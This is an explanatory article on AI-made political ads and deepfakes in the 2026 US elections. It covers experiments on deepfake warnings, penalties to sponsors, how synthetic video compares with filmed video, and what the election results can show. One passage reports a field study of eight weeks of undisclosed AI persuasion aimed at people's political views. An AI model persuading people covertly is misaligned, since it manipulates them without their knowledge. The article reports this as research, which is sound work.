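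The second experiment also included people who saw the fake without a warning. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one, and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. The third experiment used a video of a vegan influencer who appears to confess to eating meat. A warning reduced the share of people who believed the confession because of the video from 88 to 56 percent.

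Each group had only 34 to 100 people, but the pattern was similar with two very different videos. Applying the results to elections is harder, because Carter did not exist and the video was almost all that participants knew about him, while a voter in Texas had many other sources of information about Talarico. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, as people do when they judge a character in a film.

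In another respect, the experiments may understate the problem, because participants read a full-screen warning before the video, whereas the notice in Ken Paxton's ad came partway through. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the senatorial committee's Talarico video showed the words "AI-generated" in an easy-to-miss font in the lower right corner.

Other studies found the same partial protection. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two experiments in which a specific warning made an accusation video seem less reliable but only partly reduced judgments of guilt. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, published in Communication Research, Petrova (2026) found that deepfakes reduced support for the politician they showed even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not repair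 all the damage.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, suggested in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person, even if they know the scene is synthetic. The cartoonish ads of 2026 could work this way. The picture of Sherrod Brown eating a stranger's birthday cake, for example, could make him look greedy even to viewers who know it is fake.

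Warnings can also make people doubt genuine footage. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a real video of Carter was a deepfake, and the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90 to 66 percent. A politician caught on camera could benefit in the same way by claiming the recording was made with AI. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he considered this a bigger danger than voters falling for fakes. In the Catawba survey, 74 percent said they would worry that a realistic video of a candidate making a controversial statement could be fake. That doubt also makes conventional attack ads less useful, even when they quote an opponent accurately.

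### Whether the sponsor pays a price

Jungherr and his colleagues tested whether voters punish a party for using AI deceptively. In June 2024 they recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others read about such uses by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. All the participants then rated the parties.

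Ratings of the parties did not fall significantly in any group. Partisans who read about their own side's deception were more likely to say it broke the norms of campaigning, but they liked their party as much as before. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore, and found no substantial shift, which is stronger evidence than a nonsignificant result alone.

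In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, reading about AI deception raised support for a complete stop to AI development and use from 29 to 38 percent. Voters who dislike deepfakes may turn against AI before they turn against the party that used it. That would be bad for AI companies but would do little to discourage campaigns from using deepfakes.

This result is compatible with the New York University experiment, in which the sponsor lost trust, because the two studies measured different things. People have usually held their opinion of the Democratic or Republican Party for years, and a short text is unlikely to change it. Their opinion of an unfamiliar candidate is much easier to change. Jungherr and colleagues also described the deception in words, so participants never saw a deepfake or felt fooled by one. A candidate for the state legislature has more reason to worry about a penalty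 than a national party committee does, because most voters know little else about the candidate.

The party's name may also protect the candidate in a general election. A Republican who dislikes a Republican nominee's deepfake has to decide whether it is bad enough to justify helping a Democrat win. In a primary, that voter can punish the candidate by choosing another Republican. The experiments described here did not compare primaries with general elections.

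Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's words without using AI to depict him, since the public was already hostile to AI. Researchers could test this by showing one group the remarks as text and another group the synthetic Talarico delivering them.

### AI video compared with filmed video

Researchers usually study how much harm deepfakes do, but a campaign deciding whether to hire a film crew needs to know whether an AI-made ad persuades as well as a filmed one with the same message. Researchers at Utah Valley University came close to testing this in 2026. They described a fictional ballot measure to 632 people and asked how they would vote. Each participant then watched one of four videos, either real or synthetic and either for or against the measure, and answered again.

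KSL NewsRadio's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that researchers found no statistically significant difference in how much real and synthetic videos changed people's votes. Viewers rated the synthetic speakers as equally credible or more so. This is encouraging for campaigns that want to save on filming, but the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of video work equally well. If about 316 people watched each kind, it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in the share who changed their minds, which would matter a great deal in a close race.

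About 59 percent of people who saw a synthetic video believed it was real, and only half of those who saw a real video recognized it as authentic, according to Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026). People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes were no better at identifying them than those who were not at all familiar, at 41 and 42 percent.

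For campaigns, using AI and admitting it therefore carry separate political risks. The many voters who told Verasight they would turn against a candidate over AI would first have to notice it or learn about it from a label, a news report or an opponent. Generated stock footage in an unlabeled ad probably does the sponsor very little harm, while a deepfake of a Senate candidate is almost certain to make the news.

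Older research suggests that video adds little to a false claim's power to deceive. In the fall of 2020, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere ran two experiments with 5,724 people. In one, participants looked at a simulated Facebook feed that might include an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or an actor's impersonation. The deepfake was no more deceptive than the other formats, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The technology has improved enormously since then, but PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a later study in which amateur deepfakes fooled people but may have done no better than plain text.

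These findings support Kreps's advice to Paxton. If a printed accusation is about as believable as a synthetic video of it, the video's main advantage is that more people will watch, share and report on it.

### Tailored messages

Campaigns that make dozens of versions of an ad expect a message written for a particular group to persuade that group better than a general one would. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested this in two preregistered online experiments, described in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They used a language model to write arguments against people's existing views and compared four approaches. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that highly customized messages and longer conversations with a chatbot did no better than a single basic argument.

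The participants read or exchanged text, so the finding doesn't rule out an advantage for tailored video, and it doesn't apply to translations.

Persuading people is harder outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reported a field experiment in which two months of undisclosed AI persuasion barely changed people's opinions. The paper cites earlier research on 59 randomized experiments with political ads, which found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or audience. If this is true of all ads, AI-made ads probably have small effects too, and the difference in effect between an AI-made ad and a filmed one is likely even smaller.

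Campaigns with many versions of an ad can also pay to test them before airing any. Hewitt (2024) analyzed randomized tests that the firm Swayable ran on real campaign ads. Swayable's clients included candidates in every Senate race rated a toss-up before the 2020 and 2022 elections. Such firms recruit thousands of people to watch each ad online and can often identify the most persuasive one within 24 hours. The features that made ads persuasive changed between elections, so ad makers couldn't rely on what had worked in the last campaign. Replacing a below-average ad with an above-average one could decide a close race. Cheap production gives these firms more ads to test, but this mainly benefits campaigns that can pay for large samples.

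### Why strategists and researchers disagree

Strategists who defend AI-made ads often judge them by the attention they get, such as press coverage, rather than by whether they change opinions. Paxton's ad succeeded by that standard. But attention can mislead a campaign. In the AAPC Foundation's study, viewers watched more closely just as they began to distrust the message.

FiftyPlusOne speculates that campaigns may aim AI videos less at undecided voters than at online influencers who already support the candidate and will spread them. The videos could then bring in donations and followers without persuading anyone new. If so, that would explain why campaigns kept making ads that so many voters said they disliked.

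An attack ad can also hurt both candidates. Suppose a deepfake lowers its target's support by two points and its sponsor's by one. The ad would appear to work if researchers measured only the target's support, and to backfire if they measured only the sponsor's. If the voters who left each candidate stayed home, the sponsor would gain one point on the target in a two-person race. The experiments on John Carter had no sponsor, and Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about the person a fake had targeted. The New York University study measured the effect on both candidates and found more harm to the attacker, but it tested labeled ads for fictional candidates.

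Sweet told Greenwood that the practical question was about getting "to 50 percent plus one." She said AI might make an ad cheaper and faster to produce, but voters' distrust could undermine that efficiency. A campaign would need to weigh the money it saved against the votes it lost, but no published experiment has estimated both for the same ad.

### What the election result can show

Republican sponsors ran about four-fifths of the AI-made ads on the Wesleyan list, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to the headline of Javaid's post-election article, AI-generated ads "didn't sway voters." The election result is consistent with that claim, but equally consistent with the ads having slightly helped or hurt Republicans.

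AI-made ads accounted for about 2 percent of known ad spending, so they were a small part of what voters saw. Midterm voters usually turn against the president's party, which in 2026 was the Republican Party. Democrats could have won both houses for that reason even if every AI-made ad had gained its sponsor some votes.

The result of the Texas Senate race doesn't show how deepfakes affected voters, even though they were prominent in the race. Talarico was one of the year's most frequent targets and still beat Paxton. The fakes may have backfired, as Democrats had bet they would, made no difference, or lost Talarico a point in a race he was winning for other reasons. To tell which, we would need an estimate of how Texans would have voted without the fakes, and the final count doesn't provide one.

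Too much else happened in Texas at the same time to isolate the deepfakes' effect on voters. Advertisers spent heavily on the race, mostly on other ads. Talarico's campaign answered the deepfakes with its own ads, so even a careful before-and-after poll would have measured the combined effect of the deepfakes and the reply. Voters across the country were also moving toward Democrats that year.

Comparing races with and without AI-made ads would create another problem, because campaigns don't choose their tactics at random. In late October the House Republicans' campaign committee paid for an ad in North Carolina's 11th District that seemed to use AI to show the Democrat, Jamie Ager, hosting a "drag queen barn dance." The ad had no AI disclaimer, and a performer in it said she had never met Ager. Bitzer notes that the Cook Political Report, which rates congressional races, had moved the district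 to "Lean Democratic." If Republicans saved their most aggressive ads for races they were increasingly likely to lose, AI-made ads would be associated with defeats even if each ad helped the Republican candidate.

A researcher could adjust for this by comparing each result with a forecast made before the ads ran. By early December no published post-election analysis appeared to have done so, and there may not be enough races for it to work. If results typically differ from forecasts by five points for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI-made ads change a candidate's share of the vote by one point, the researcher would need about 780 races, half with AI-made ads and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and the House has only 435 seats.
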